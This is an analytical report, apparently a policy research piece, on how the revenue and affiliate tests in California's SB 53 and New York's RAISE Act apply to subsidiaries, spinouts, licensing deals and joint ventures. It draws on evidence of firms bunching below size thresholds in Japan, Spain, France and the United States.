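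The Attorney General's new AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, will run it. The unit also has to cover privacy, online scams, chatbot safety and intimate images, which will compete with its RAISE Act work. The Act requires DIGIT to consider forwarding incident reports and internal-use assessments to the Attorney General, but it doesn't require the same for suspected failures to register.

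*New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) reported that in September the office urged anyone with inside knowledge of illegal practices at AI companies to use its whistleblower portal, anonymously if they wished. The invitation isn't limited to safety staff, so an accountant who knew that a lab had left out an affiliate could use it. But the RAISE Act itself wouldn't protect the accountant from being fired.

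### California's yearly review of the definition

California's Department of Technology must make recommendations to the Legislature each year, starting by January 1, 2027, on the definition of a large frontier developer, but it can't change the definition itself. It must consult academics, companies, the open-source community and governments, and consider similar thresholds elsewhere. If a federal law or regulation adopts a definition, the department must align with it as far as SB 53's purposes allow.

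The revenue test performs differently on each of the three qualities that the department must favor: early answers, simplicity and outside verification.

A developer should ideally be able to tell whether it is covered before it starts to train or deploy a model. The revenue test makes this easy for a company with billions in sales, and fairly easy for a lab that trains and releases a model in the same year, because the relevant revenue has already been earned. It is harder for a project that runs into the next year. A lab that starts training in October 2027 and plans a release in March 2028 can't be sure in October which duties will apply to the release, because they depend on its revenue through December. A change of owner in February could also change those duties.

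The test is simple for the companies that bring in most of the industry's revenue. Anthropic, for example, can check one line of its accounts. But a lab with $310 million in sales and a large owner has to apply two undefined terms, "control" and "annual gross revenues", to companies whose books it may not be able to see. Developers whose status is in doubt are therefore the most likely to need legal advice.

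Outside verification is the test's weakest point. Public companies publish audited revenue and name their largest voting shareholders, so anyone can check whether they meet the test. Private labs in the United States usually publish neither their accounts nor their shareholder agreements, and SB 53 doesn't require them to show anyone the calculation. The department could recommend a definition based on figures that companies already report to the state's tax agency, as California did for its climate laws. State officials could then check a lab's calculation, but the public still couldn't, because tax returns are confidential.

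## Could a subsidiary or spinout avoid the heavier duties?

Moving an AI lab into another company in the same corporate group doesn't avoid the heavier duties, because the affiliate rule counts the group's combined revenue. A company has a better chance of avoiding them if it gives up control of the lab, or if it sells a model that somebody else trained. The result depends on who trained the model, who controls that company, how much revenue it and its affiliates had in the previous year, and who releases the model.

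Suppose a software company earned $8 billion last year and wants to sell a model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, twice the compute threshold. The table shows what happens if a wholly owned lab, a sister company, a spinout or an independent lab trains it. It also covers a new lab that sells its own model and a joint venture of five large companies.

| Structure | Who trained the model? | Who controls the trainer? | Revenue that counts | Who releases the model? | Is the trainer a large frontier developer? |
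|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly owned subsidiary | The subsidiary | The software company | $8.12 billion | The software company | Yes |
| Sister company | The sister company | A holding company that also owns the software company | At least $8.12 billion | The software company | Yes |
| Spinout | The spinout | Nobody, if the former parent's contracts don't amount to control | $420 million | The spinout and its former parent | Probably not |
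| New independent lab | The lab | Its founders, who control nothing else | None | The lab | Not in its first year |
| Independent trainer and large seller | The trainer | Its founders, who control nothing else | $400 million in license fees | The software company | No |
| Joint venture | The venture | No single partner | $60 million | The partners | Probably not in California; less clear in New York |

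### Subsidiaries and sister companies

The wholly owned subsidiary earned $120 million from its own customers. It is a frontier developer because it trained the model, and its parent controls it under every test. The parent's $8 billion therefore counts toward the $500 million threshold. Adding more subsidiaries, such as one to own the chips and another to own the model, makes no difference because they would all be affiliates.

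The structure does affect who owes the duties. If the parent has never trained a frontier model, it is not a frontier developer, even though its revenue makes the subsidiary a large frontier developer. The subsidiary has to write the framework, and the Attorney General would seek any fine from the subsidiary. But if the parent's engineers ran the training on the parent's chips, a court could find that the parent "has trained" the model and owes the duties too, even if the paperwork names only the subsidiary.

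A group might also try to avoid the transparency report by having a subsidiary develop the model and give it to the parent. A developer deploys a model by making it available to "a third party". The subsidiary could argue that its parent isn't a third party, so giving it the model isn't deployment. The parent could then sell the model to the public and argue that it owes no report because it isn't a frontier developer.

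This would probably fail. If the two companies are treated as separate, the subsidiary deployed the model when it gave the model to its parent, and if they are treated as one business, the parent's release is also the subsidiary's. The subsidiary's best argument is that "third party" often means someone outside the corporate group, but even then it would have made the model available to outsiders through its parent.

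Making the lab a sister company of the software company instead of its subsidiary doesn't help either. If a holding company owns both, they are under common control, so the software company's $8 billion still counts.

This rule also limits the usual kind of spin-off, in which a parent gives its shares in a subsidiary, here the lab, to its own shareholders. Right afterward, the same people own both companies in the same proportions. If thousands of small investors own the parent, nobody controls either company and the two are no longer affiliates. But if a founder has 55 percent of the votes in the parent and receives the same share in the lab, the founder controls both. The lab remains a large frontier developer until the founder gives up control of one of the two companies.

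### A spinout that keeps its former parent as a customer

Now suppose the software company sells 70 percent of the lab to several investors, none of whom controls it. The company keeps 30 percent and signs ten-year contracts to supply the lab's computing and to buy access to its models for $300 million a year.

The lab has trained a frontier model, so it is still a frontier developer and keeps the basic duties. But if the software company no longer controls the lab, the $8 billion no longer counts toward the lab's revenue. The lab's total is then $420 million, made up of $120 million from its other customers and $300 million from its former parent.

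The contract is a risk for the lab in two ways. First, the payments count toward its revenue. While both companies were in one group, the lab had a good argument for leaving out sales between them, but after the separation the software company is an ordinary customer. If it paid $400 million a year instead of $300 million, the lab would have $520 million in revenue and would pass the $500 million threshold without counting any affiliates.

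The other risk is that the contract gives the software company control, since the US securities regulator's definition of control, in Rule 405, includes power held by contract. A right to buy the lab's models at a fixed price probably isn't control, but a right to approve its training plans, delay its releases or replace its chief executive probably would be, at least when combined with 30 percent of the votes. The terms that would best protect the software company's access to the models are also the ones most likely to make it an affiliate again.

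Neither law has a rule for companies that separate partway through a year, so it is also unclear when the change takes effect. If the sale closes in June 2027, the natural reading is that the test counts last year's revenue of the lab's current affiliates, so the lab stops being large on the day of the sale. But an Attorney General could argue that the companies that "collectively had" the revenue in 2026 were the affiliates of 2026, and that the lab stays large until January 2028.

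### What the former parent still owes

A spinout is much less likely to free a parent from the heavier duties if the parent has trained frontier models itself. Both laws define a frontier developer as a person who "has trained" a frontier model, and neither sets an expiry date for that status. The law firm guide *California SB 53* (Acheson and Epstein, 2025) concludes that a developer remains subject to the law for a model even if it later uses less computing than the threshold. A parent that trained a frontier model in 2025 is therefore still a large frontier developer after it sells its lab if it continues to earn $8 billion a year.

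The sale could still narrow the parent's framework, which must cover "the large frontier developer's frontier models". Those probably don't include models the spinout trains later.

The rule on transparency reports is worded differently. The text published by the California Legislature requires a frontier developer to publish a report before or while deploying "a new frontier model", and the sentence doesn't require that the developer trained the model. New York's section 1421, as published by the New York State Senate, has the same wording. Under a literal reading, a parent that is a large frontier developer because of its old models would have to publish a full report, with risk summaries, each time it released one of the spinout's new models.

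The parent could reasonably reply that the drafters seem to have had the developer's own models in mind, since the risk summaries have to describe assessments made under the developer's own framework. The literal reading would also be odd for cloud companies, because one that had trained a single frontier model would owe a report on every competitor's frontier model it resold. Still, a parent that wanted to be safe could publish the report, using information from the spinout.

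The parent could instead train the model and then transfer it to the spinout. The spinout wouldn't have trained anything, so it wouldn't be a frontier developer until it started a large enough training run of its own. The transfer would count as deployment, so the parent would owe a full report at that point. But if the spinout then sold the model unchanged, it would have no duties under either law.

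### A new lab with no revenue last year

Because the test uses the previous year's revenue, an independent lab founded in 2027 can't count as large that year based on its own revenue. It could raise $5 billion, train a model with 10^27 operations and sell $3 billion of access to it by December without needing a frontier AI framework. This is the simplest of the six structures and doesn't depend on an undefined term, as long as nobody who controls the lab has other large businesses.

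The advantage ends on January 1, 2028, when the lab's $3 billion of sales in 2027 makes it a large frontier developer. Its founders couldn't avoid the heavier duties by starting another company that January to train the next model. They would control both companies, so the older one's $3 billion would count toward the newer one's total. They would have to give someone else control of one company, and do so again whenever the newest company's annual revenue exceeded $500 million.

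### One company trains and another sells

A company that has not trained any models is not a frontier developer, regardless of its revenue or how many people use the model it sells. *More on SB 53* predicted that large companies would come to use frontier models mostly by licensing and customizing another company's model, mainly because most companies would find training their own too expensive with or without SB 53.

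In the table, an independent lab trains the model and the software company takes in $2 billion a year selling it to customers. The lab deploys the model when it gives the software company access, so the lab must provide the basic transparency report, but the software company does not have to provide any report.

This arrangement also means that the company required to report incidents may not have the best information about them. The trainer must report a critical safety incident once it discovers one. But the seller deals with the customers and may run the model on its own computers, so it could easily learn of an incident first. Neither law requires the seller to tell the state or the trainer. The two companies could add a duty to tell the trainer to their contract, but neither law requires them to.

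License fees limit how far the arrangement can grow. If the software company pays the lab 25 percent of its $2 billion in sales, the lab earns exactly $500 million and is still not large. At 30 percent it earns $600 million and becomes large the following January. If sales grew to $10 billion, any fee above 5 percent would put the lab over the threshold. An earlier version of the bill would have set a much tighter limit, with a revenue threshold of $100 million before amendments raised it to $500 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

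These fees can be large. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, a start-up that had trained its own models, and reportedly paid it about $650 million, mostly to license those models. The deal came long before SB 53, so the threshold can't have been the reason for it. But a frontier developer that recorded a payment of that size as revenue in one year would count as a large frontier developer the next, even if it had no other customers.

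The software company could support the lab by buying shares instead of paying fees, because money from investors doesn't count as revenue. But each purchase gives it a larger stake and probably more say in who runs the lab, which brings the lab closer to having an affiliate with $8 billion in revenue. Fees would bring the lab's own revenue closer to $500 million, so a lab with one big backer moves closer to meeting the test either way.

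### A joint venture that no partner controls

Suppose five companies each have $10 billion in revenue and each own 20 percent of a lab. Each company appoints one of the lab's five directors, decisions require three votes, and the companies have not agreed to vote together. The lab had $60 million in revenue last year.

No partner can direct the lab alone, so the best reading of California's law is that the lab has no controlling owner and only its own $60 million in revenue counts. As with an equal joint venture, the Attorney General could argue that the partners control the lab jointly, and the argument would be stronger if they had to agree unanimously on the budget or on each release.

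New York has a more direct argument because its definition of a person includes groups "acting in concert." If setting up a lab under a signed agreement, paying for it and sharing its models counts as acting in concert, the five companies are one person that owns the whole lab, and their total revenue is $50.06 billion. The partners would reply that companies that can outvote one another are not acting in concert, and that a plan to share a lab is different from a plan to vote as a bloc. Neither reading is clearly better.

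How the partners fund the lab also matters. If each paid $90 million a year for access to its models, their combined $450 million would raise the lab's revenue from $60 million to $510 million, making it a large frontier developer. Capital contributions would avoid this. If one partner's engineers trained the model on that partner's chips, the partner itself, with $10 billion in revenue, might be the frontier developer.

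### Whose computing counts when a company modifies a model?

Separating the trainer from the seller works only if the seller can customize the model without becoming a frontier developer. That depends on an unclear sentence in both laws. The computing that counts toward the 10^26 threshold includes "the original training run" and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".

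Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, and a bank with $20 billion in revenue licenses it and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. If the bank counts only its own computing, it reaches one percent of the 10^26 threshold and has no duties. If it must also count the original run, the total is 3.01 × 10^26, which would make the bank a frontier developer, and its revenue would make it a large frontier developer.

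*More on SB 53* says that a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model has no duties under the law. A commenter disagreed, quoting the law's sentence on computing power and asking why the original training run wouldn't count. The wording gives the commenter some support, because "a preceding foundation model" is not limited to models that the same developer trained.

Published guides don't settle the question. Acheson and Epstein advise companies to list every foundation model they have "trained, fine-tuned, or modified" and estimate the cumulative computing used for each, which a cautious bank might take to include the original training run. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. Neither guide addresses cases where two unrelated companies did the work.

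The bank has the better argument. A frontier developer is defined by the computing that "the person has used, or intends to use", and those words would have very little effect if a company that modifies a model had to count another company's training run as its own.

The second reason comes from an earlier bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. It treated modifiers as developers only if they fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 has no such minimum. If it counted the original training run toward a modifier's total, a company could become a frontier developer with a small amount of fine-tuning. That would make the bill far broader than SB 1047 on this point, but the Assembly committee described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

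The bank's reading leaves a gap, because a frontier model could have no frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and sells it to another, which adds 6 × 10^25 more. The finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier model, but neither company used 10^26 itself. Two subsidiaries of the same parent could try this too, because both laws add up affiliates' revenue but not their computing.

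An Attorney General would have a much stronger case here than against the bank. The sentence on computing seems written for a model built in stages, and a court would be reluctant to find that a frontier model has no developer. In New York, two companies that planned the split together could count as one person acting in concert. A court could require the second company to count the first company's run if the two had planned the work together, without requiring the same of an ordinary licensee. But no court has ruled on this, and the statutes don't contain that distinction.

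*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends counting all the computing a project uses to produce its final system. That would prevent a developer from leaving out early stages of training, but it wouldn't determine which of two companies is responsible. The paper also suggests that policymakers may want to regulate developers or families of models, since two models from the same base can differ by only a little fine-tuning.

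A company could also stay below 10^26 operations through distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The original RAISE Act covered distilled models if the computing for them cost more than $5 million, but the final version leaves them out, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. SB 53 doesn't mention distillation either. A spinout could therefore use its former parent's model to train a smaller one with 5 × 10^25 operations and probably avoid even the basic duties. A state could argue that the larger model's computing should count as part of the "original training run", but the smaller model had its own training run.

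### How a court could respond to a sham

The instruction to construe SB 53 liberally would help California most where the law's terms are open to interpretation, such as "control", "third party" and "has trained". It would help much less against a seller that had trained nothing, because a court would have to disregard the definition of a frontier developer to rule for the state. The lab could also cite the Legislature's stated aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, though a spinout with a leading model and a former parent worth billions would not fit that description well.

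Courts can also disregard the legal separation between companies. Epps Coulson's *Shared Enterprise Liability and Alter Ego Liability In California Law* describes separateness as a legal fiction that courts keep "only so long as it continues to describe reality". In California, the state would generally have to show that the companies shared ownership and interests so closely that they were not really separate, and that treating them as separate would be unfair. Typical evidence includes shared bank accounts, shared managers and a company with too little money to meet its debts.

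This doctrine fits a subsidiary better than a spinout. The affiliate rule already counts the parent's revenue, so the state wouldn't need the doctrine to show that the subsidiary is large, but it might need the doctrine to collect a fine if the subsidiary has no money. With a spinout, the state would have to persuade the court to disregard the legal separateness of a company that has its own directors and is 70 percent owned by outside investors. That would be difficult unless the investors were owners in name only, and in that case the state could more easily prove that the former parent still had control.

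Section 1427 of New York's law, as published by the New York State Senate, lets a large frontier developer argue that somebody else is responsible for harm from a catastrophic risk or a critical safety incident. If one company trains a model and another sells it, the trainer could blame the seller for removing a safeguard. But the section's penalties are for failures such as not publishing a document or not reporting an incident, and blaming the seller for the harm wouldn't excuse those.

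### Clauses that earlier bills contained

SB 1047 directed courts to "disregard corporate formalities" and hold affiliated companies jointly liable if the companies had purposely and unreasonably arranged their structure to limit or avoid liability, and if that structure would frustrate a court order or the recovery of penalties or damages. A related clause voided any contract that shifted a developer's liability to customers in exchange for access to its products.

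Those clauses made sense in SB 1047, because its much larger penalties gave a developer good reason to put a risky model in a company with few assets. The penalty for a first violation that caused injury, property damage or an imminent threat to public safety could reach 10 percent of the market price of the computing used to train the model, and the penalty for a later one could reach 30 percent. For a training run that cost $140 million, the maximum penalties would be $14 million and $42 million. The Attorney General could also sue for damages.

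As introduced in March 2025, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) contained the clause on corporate formalities and the ban on shifting liability by contract, in nearly the same words as SB 1047. The first amended version, also published by the New York State Senate, kept both. The second amended version, which became the original RAISE Act, dropped both, and neither SB 53 nor the current RAISE Act includes them.

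A lab could argue that legislators considered an anti-avoidance rule and rejected it. The argument is stronger in New York, where legislators removed the clause from the same bill, than in California, where the clause was in SB 1047, a separate bill from SB 53. The committee's list of amendments that narrowed SB 53 mentions no such clause. Even in New York, the argument shouldn't prevent a court from using its ordinary power to look behind a sham company.

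Keeping the clause would probably have done little to stop a company from avoiding the $500 million threshold. It made affiliated companies share liability for a violation, but a spinout that is not a large frontier developer doesn't violate the law by having no framework, so there would be no liability to share. The affiliate rule does more to prevent avoidance because it applies regardless of the companies' motives. SB 1047 didn't need that rule because it had no revenue test.

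New York also dropped a clause on model transfers, and that loss matters more. Under the original RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred all its intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none, the buyer became "the large developer" and took on the duties from then on. A seller that kept even a license to use the model kept the duties too. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that, like SB 53, has no transfer clause.

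Suppose a start-up with no revenue trains a frontier model and sells it outright to the software company for $600 million. Under the original act, the software company would have become the large developer. Under the current laws, it isn't a developer because it trained nothing, so the heavier duties don't apply to it. If the sale price counts as revenue, the start-up becomes a large frontier developer the following January and takes on those duties, even though it has already sold its only model.

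The transfer clause also covered models trained by universities. A university could train a frontier model for academic research without becoming a large developer, but a company that acquired all the rights to the model would take on the duties. The current law keeps the university exemption, now in section 1426 as published by the New York State Senate, but not the transfer clause. A company that bought a university's model would now have no duties unless it trained a frontier model of its own.

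The New York State Senate's *Section 1428. Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement whenever "ownership of the frontier model is transferred", and in places it calls the developer "such owner". The state could cite those words to argue that whoever owns a model is its developer, but the argument is weak because the Act's definition of a frontier developer is based on training and doesn't mention ownership.

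The same section could help expose a spinout that is still large, because a private developer's list of 5 percent owners goes back five years and would include its former parent. But a spinout that considers itself below the threshold wouldn't file a statement.

DIGIT could write a rule on control that covers a former parent with long-term contracts. It probably couldn't treat the buyer of a finished model as a frontier developer, because that would contradict the statute. In California, closing a gap in the definition would take a new law. According to the Assembly committee, an earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covered, but lawmakers replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology.

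### Would a company do this?

No company is known to have restructured to get below the $500 million threshold. The xAI and OpenAI deals of the past two years are not examples, because both labs would be above the threshold in any case. A smaller deal between private companies could go unnoticed.

A spinout would also be a poor trade for a company whose main products depend on the lab's model. The software company would receive money for the 70 percent of the lab that it sold, but it would lose the power to choose the lab's directors. It couldn't stop the lab from dropping the research it cared about most, or from selling to competitors once any exclusive contract ended. If the lab's investors accepted an offer from a rival, a 30 percent stake might not be enough to block the sale. In return, the lab would no longer have to publish a framework and risk summaries, and would avoid fines whose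 maximum starts at $1 million per violation.

Licensing requires a company to give up much less, because a company that never had a lab loses nothing by not building one. The threshold is also more likely to affect the details of a deal that companies want for other reasons. An investor already planning to buy part of a lab might accept fewer board seats so that its revenue isn't added to the lab's, and a lab expecting $510 million in license fees might ask to receive some of the money the following year.

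## Do companies restructure to stay below size thresholds?

Companies do restructure to stay below size thresholds when it costs little. Researchers in Japan, Spain, France and the United States have found more companies just below a legal size limit than they would expect without the rule. But most of these companies were far smaller than an AI developer with $500 million in revenue, and many changed their paperwork more than their actual operations.

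Economists call this excess "bunching". To measure it, they count the companies in narrow size bands around the threshold and estimate how many each band would contain without the rule. Suppose they expect 100 companies with revenue between $490 million and $500 million, and 98 between $500 million and $510 million. If the actual numbers are 128 and 70, about 28 companies have probably moved below the threshold.

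The numbers alone don't show how companies stayed below the threshold. A company on course for $505 million could turn customers away and really become smaller. It could make the same sales but report only $499 million. Or it could move some customers to a second company with the same owner, so that neither exceeds the threshold.

### Japanese companies that split

Japan introduced a 3 percent value-added tax in April 1989. A company normally paid the state the tax it collected from customers, minus the tax it had paid to suppliers. In most industries, companies with sales of up to 500 million yen (about $3.3 million) could instead assume that their purchases were 80 percent of their sales. If they bought less than that, they kept the difference in tax.

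For example, a company with sales of 500 million yen and purchases of 325 million collected 15 million yen in tax from customers and paid 9.75 million in tax to suppliers. It owed the state only 3 million, so it kept 2.25 million yen a year (about $15,000), none of which it could have kept above the threshold.

*The response of firms to eligibility thresholds* (Onji, 2006) used a survey of listed companies and their subsidiaries to compare sales in 1988 and 1990, with about 14,800 companies in each year. The concentration of companies at the threshold rose by 12.4 percent, and nearly all of the increase remained after Onji adjusted for changes in industry, age and other traits. Companies with sales between about 570 million and 990 million yen became less common. A company in that range could split in half and bring both halves below the threshold.

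Onji then examined 7,619 subsidiaries founded between 1985 and 1998, and estimated that the tax rule accounted for 10.7 to 12.7 percent of those founded between July 1988 and March 1991. One trucking group, S-Line, founded a subsidiary in November 1988 with the same address, telephone number and representative as an existing one. The two had combined sales of 529 million yen, just above the threshold.

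Splitting was cheap because the same owner could keep both halves and the registration tax on a new company started at 150,000 yen, or about $1,000. Japan's rule against splitting mainly applied when a parent set up the new company with assets instead of cash and related parties held the shares, so a parent could easily avoid it by funding the new company with cash. The affiliate rule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be much harder to avoid, since it would add the two S-Line companies' sales together however the group had financed them.

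Smaller groups did most of the splitting. Onji found no significant response among subsidiaries whose parents were larger than the median. This is a reason to doubt that a company with $500 million in revenue would split, although the larger groups' tax savings were tiny, which may also explain why they didn't respond.

The AI laws impose paperwork rather than a tax, but paperwork alone can affect how companies behave. Suzuki and Kawakubo (2021), in *Are SMEs Avoiding Compliance Costs?*, studied how Japanese manufacturers responded to several later changes to the tax and attributed the response mainly to compliance costs.

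### Spanish companies that reported less revenue

Spain's tax agency has a special unit for companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. The unit has more auditors per company, and they are better qualified on average. Tax rates and filing requirements are the same on both sides of the threshold, so a company that stays below it mainly avoids scrutiny.

Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied 285,570 companies with reported revenue of €3 million to €9 million between 1995 and 2007. They fitted a smooth curve to the numbers of companies away from the €6 million threshold and used it to estimate how many would have been near €6 million if the threshold didn't exist. Companies within reach of the threshold lowered their reported revenue by an average of €94,000, or about 1.6 percent, counting those that didn't lower it at all. Those that did lowered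 it by an estimated €276,000 to €520,000.

The accounts suggest that many of these companies were misreporting. Reported spending on materials fell from almost 80 percent of revenue just below the threshold to 78 percent just above it, while wages rose from 10 to 11 percent. If companies had simply produced less, both shares should have moved in the same direction. The pattern fits companies that hid revenue, overstated purchases and understated wages, all of which can reduce taxes. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez had only anecdotal evidence of companies splitting to stay below the threshold.

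Companies did not visibly bunch below a separate revenue threshold that lowered small companies' corporate tax rate by five percentage points. They seem to have cared more about avoiding auditors than about getting the lower rate. An AI developer might similarly care more about avoiding regulators' attention than about the cost of writing a framework. But neither state routinely audits large frontier developers, so in that respect companies have less to avoid by staying below the $500 million threshold than by staying below Spain's.

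### The dispute over France's 50-employee rules

French companies with 50 or more employees must set up a works council (a body that represents employees) and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) examines the effect of these rules using tax records from 1995 to 2007. Its main analysis covers about 200,000 manufacturing companies a year. Many companies had 49 employees, and far fewer had 50. From the shape of the distribution, the paper estimates that the rules cost companies above the threshold the equivalent of a 2.3 percent tax on labor.

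They treated most of this as a real change in size. In their model, some companies that would otherwise have had 50 to 58 employees stopped at 49. Annual hours per worker rose by about 3.6 percent just below the 50-employee threshold, which is consistent with companies using overtime to avoid hiring.

Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, challenged this account. When they used payroll records to recalculate headcounts under the definition companies use on their tax returns, the spike at 49 disappeared. Random mistakes would not explain the difference, because companies with 50 employees often left out one, those with 51 left out two, and so on, so that each could report 49.

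Garicano and colleagues had doubted that false reporting could explain much, because France had 2,190 labor inspectors and employees are hard to hide. They also found a drop at 50 employees in one count based on payroll records, though it was less clear than in the tax data. But the pattern that Askenazy and colleagues found is hard to explain unless companies were deliberately reporting fewer employees than they had. Much of the spike at 49 probably came from false reporting, which makes the 2.3 percent estimate less reliable as a measure of what companies paid to comply.

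There was also some evidence that companies split to stay below the threshold. The drop at 50 employees was smaller when Garicano and colleagues added up the employees of companies in the same group. But companies that belonged to no group also bunched below 50, so splitting can't be the whole explanation.

The French evidence is relevant to AI developers because companies seem to have avoided works councils by declaring too few employees. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from about 25 to 60 percent when the number of employees they declared passed 49. Askenazy and colleagues suggest that unions and employees relied on the declared number because the legally correct number was hard to calculate and not public. A private AI lab's revenue for the $500 million test is also hard to calculate and not public.

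### American companies that replaced shares with debt

Some US securities rules depend on a company's "public float", the market value of the shares that its affiliates do not own. Ewens, Xiao and Xu (2022), in *Regulatory Costs of Being Public*, collected this figure from listed companies' annual reports for 1994 to 2018. They studied thresholds of $25 million, $75 million and $700 million, and found that companies clustered just below each one, but only in years when its rule applied.

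The companies stayed below the threshold mainly by borrowing more and paying out more to shareholders. They were also more likely to release bad news in the quarter that determined their float. Ewens and colleagues found no significant change in investment or other operations, and estimated that the total cost of the disclosure and governance rules was 4.1 percent of the median company's market value.

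That estimate depends on the cost to a company of taking on extra debt, a figure the researchers took from earlier work. *Estimating Firms' Responses to Securities Regulation Using a Bunching Approach* found only modest bunching at $75 million after 2002, and virtually none from 2010 to 2015. It also notes that nobody can observe what companies spend to keep their float down, so the amount of bunching alone does not show the cost of complying.

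An AI lab couldn't stay under the $500 million threshold by replacing shares with debt, because that wouldn't change its revenue. Ewens and colleagues left out a separate revenue condition at the $700 million threshold partly because they considered gross revenue much harder to manipulate than float. Small companies in Spain did manipulate their revenue, but a lab with $500 million in revenue usually has outside auditors, as well as investors who want to see high sales.

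### Two federal rules against avoidance

Section 448(c) of the Internal Revenue Code lets businesses use a simpler tax accounting method if their average gross receipts over three years are no more than $25 million, a limit that rises with inflation. The test combines the receipts of companies that the tax code treats as a single employer, generally those with more than 50 percent common ownership. According to The Tax Adviser, this rule is meant to stop larger businesses from spinning off separate companies to qualify.

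The test also scales up receipts from years shorter than 12 months. If a business starts at the start of August and takes in $15 million by the end of December, the test multiplies that by 12 and divides by five, which gives $36 million. The test also includes a predecessor's receipts, so a business can't exclude its past receipts by moving into a new company.

Federal merger rules have a broader safeguard. Companies must notify the government before certain large deals, and section 801.90 of the rules disregards any transaction or device used to avoid notification. In 2016 Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business for $6.1 billion. A newly created company paid less than $1,000 for the voting shares and held them for several months, while Canon held an option to take them over. US authorities treated this as a device to avoid notification, and Canon and Toshiba each paid $2.5 million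 to settle the case in 2019.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act have only one of these four features:

| Feature | Federal rule that has it | SB 53 and the RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Combines related companies | Section 448(c) | Yes, through the affiliate rule |
| Scales up a short year | Section 448(c) | No |
| Counts a predecessor's revenue | Section 448(c) | No |
| Disregards devices meant to avoid the rule | Section 801.90 | No |

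The affiliate rule is the most important of the four, and it may cover more companies than section 448(c) because control can exist below 50 percent ownership. A predecessor rule would matter mainly when a company ceases to exist. For example, a lab that earned $900 million in 2026 might move its staff and customers into a new company in January 2027 and then dissolve, and the new company would train the next model. The new company could argue that it had no revenue in 2026 and that a dissolved company can't be its affiliate. An Attorney General could respond that the old company was under common control when it earned the money, but a predecessor rule would settle the dispute.

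A rule like section 801.90 could cover a spinout even if the former parent had given up control. But the state would have to prove why the companies separated, and the companies could usually point to another business reason.

### What would splitting cost an AI developer?

Neither AI law includes an estimate of what the heavier duties cost. A rough comparison is the average of $770,000 that smaller listed companies spent on complying with internal-control rules before 2007, according to a 2009 survey by the US securities regulator cited by Ewens and colleagues. A frontier AI framework requires more specialized work. If the heavier duties took ten employees at $400,000 each and $1 million of outside help, they would cost $5 million a year, or 1 percent of revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold. The extra cost would be lower for a lab that already published a safety policy and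 assessed its models voluntarily.

A gain or loss of one percent of revenue can matter. The Japanese company in the example above gained only 0.45 percent of its sales, and companies like it did split. But a Japanese owner could keep both halves, while the owner of an AI lab would have to give up control of one.

Suppose a lab with $520 million in revenue is worth $5 billion. At a 10 percent discount rate, avoiding $5 million in costs every year forever is worth $50 million today, or 1 percent of the lab's value. Splitting the lab would therefore lose money if the two halves were together worth more than 1 percent less than the original, even before fees for lawyers and bankers. A larger loss seems likely, because each half would need its own researchers and computing or have to pay the other half for them.

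The savings would also be temporary if the lab were growing quickly. Suppose it splits into equal halves on January 1, 2027, with different controlling owners, and their combined revenue doubles that year. The original company remains a large frontier developer in 2027 because it had $520 million in revenue in 2026, while the new company avoids the heavier duties for that year. But each half takes in $520 million in 2027, so in 2028 both are large frontier developers and both have to write a framework.

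The lab could turn customers away instead. If it keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar of sales after costs, giving up $10 million in revenue would cost it $5 million, as much as complying with the heavier duties for a year. So refusing sales would make sense only if the lab expected revenue between $500 million and about $510 million.

Fines don't change this calculation much, since the maximum for a first violation is $1 million in either state. A company that cared only about money might ignore the heavier duties and risk being caught, but it would also risk its reputation and its relationships with customers and regulators, which could easily be worth more than the fine.

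Changing how revenue is counted would be much cheaper than any of this. A lab could record only its own share of sales through a cloud company, or agree to provide a service in January instead of December. The Spanish and French studies suggest companies are most likely to use methods like these, which leave the business almost unchanged and are hard for outsiders to check. A lab might have a legitimate reason for either choice, so even an honest company could end up below the threshold this way.

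### Why bunching would be hard to detect

The Spanish study covered hundreds of thousands of companies, but very few companies have trained a frontier model, so a cluster of them just below $500 million in revenue would be hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose researchers would normally expect one frontier developer to have revenue between $400 million and $500 million. If they found three, there would be about an 8 percent chance of finding at least that many by luck.

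Fast growth makes the problem worse. A company growing 5 percent a year takes about two years to go from $450 million to $500 million in annual revenue. One that doubles every year takes about eight weeks, and one that grows twelvefold in a year, as Anthropic nearly did between 2024 and 2025, takes about 15 days. Because the AI laws use one total per calendar year, most fast-growing labs will never have an annual total just below $500 million, whether or not they are trying to stay under the threshold.

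Investigators would be more likely to detect restructuring by examining individual companies. They could check whether a lab with revenue near $500 million had changed its accounting method, delayed a large contract until January, or removed an investor's board seats just before a deal closed. Most of that evidence would be in private contracts and emails, which an Attorney General could subpoena but an economist usually couldn't see.

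## Why did both states choose revenue, and would another measure work better?

California added a revenue test to SB 53 in July 2025 to protect start-ups. New York adopted the same test in 2026, mainly to match California's law. Neither state's lawmakers appear to have chosen revenue as a sign of how dangerous a company's models are.

### How California moved from training cost to revenue

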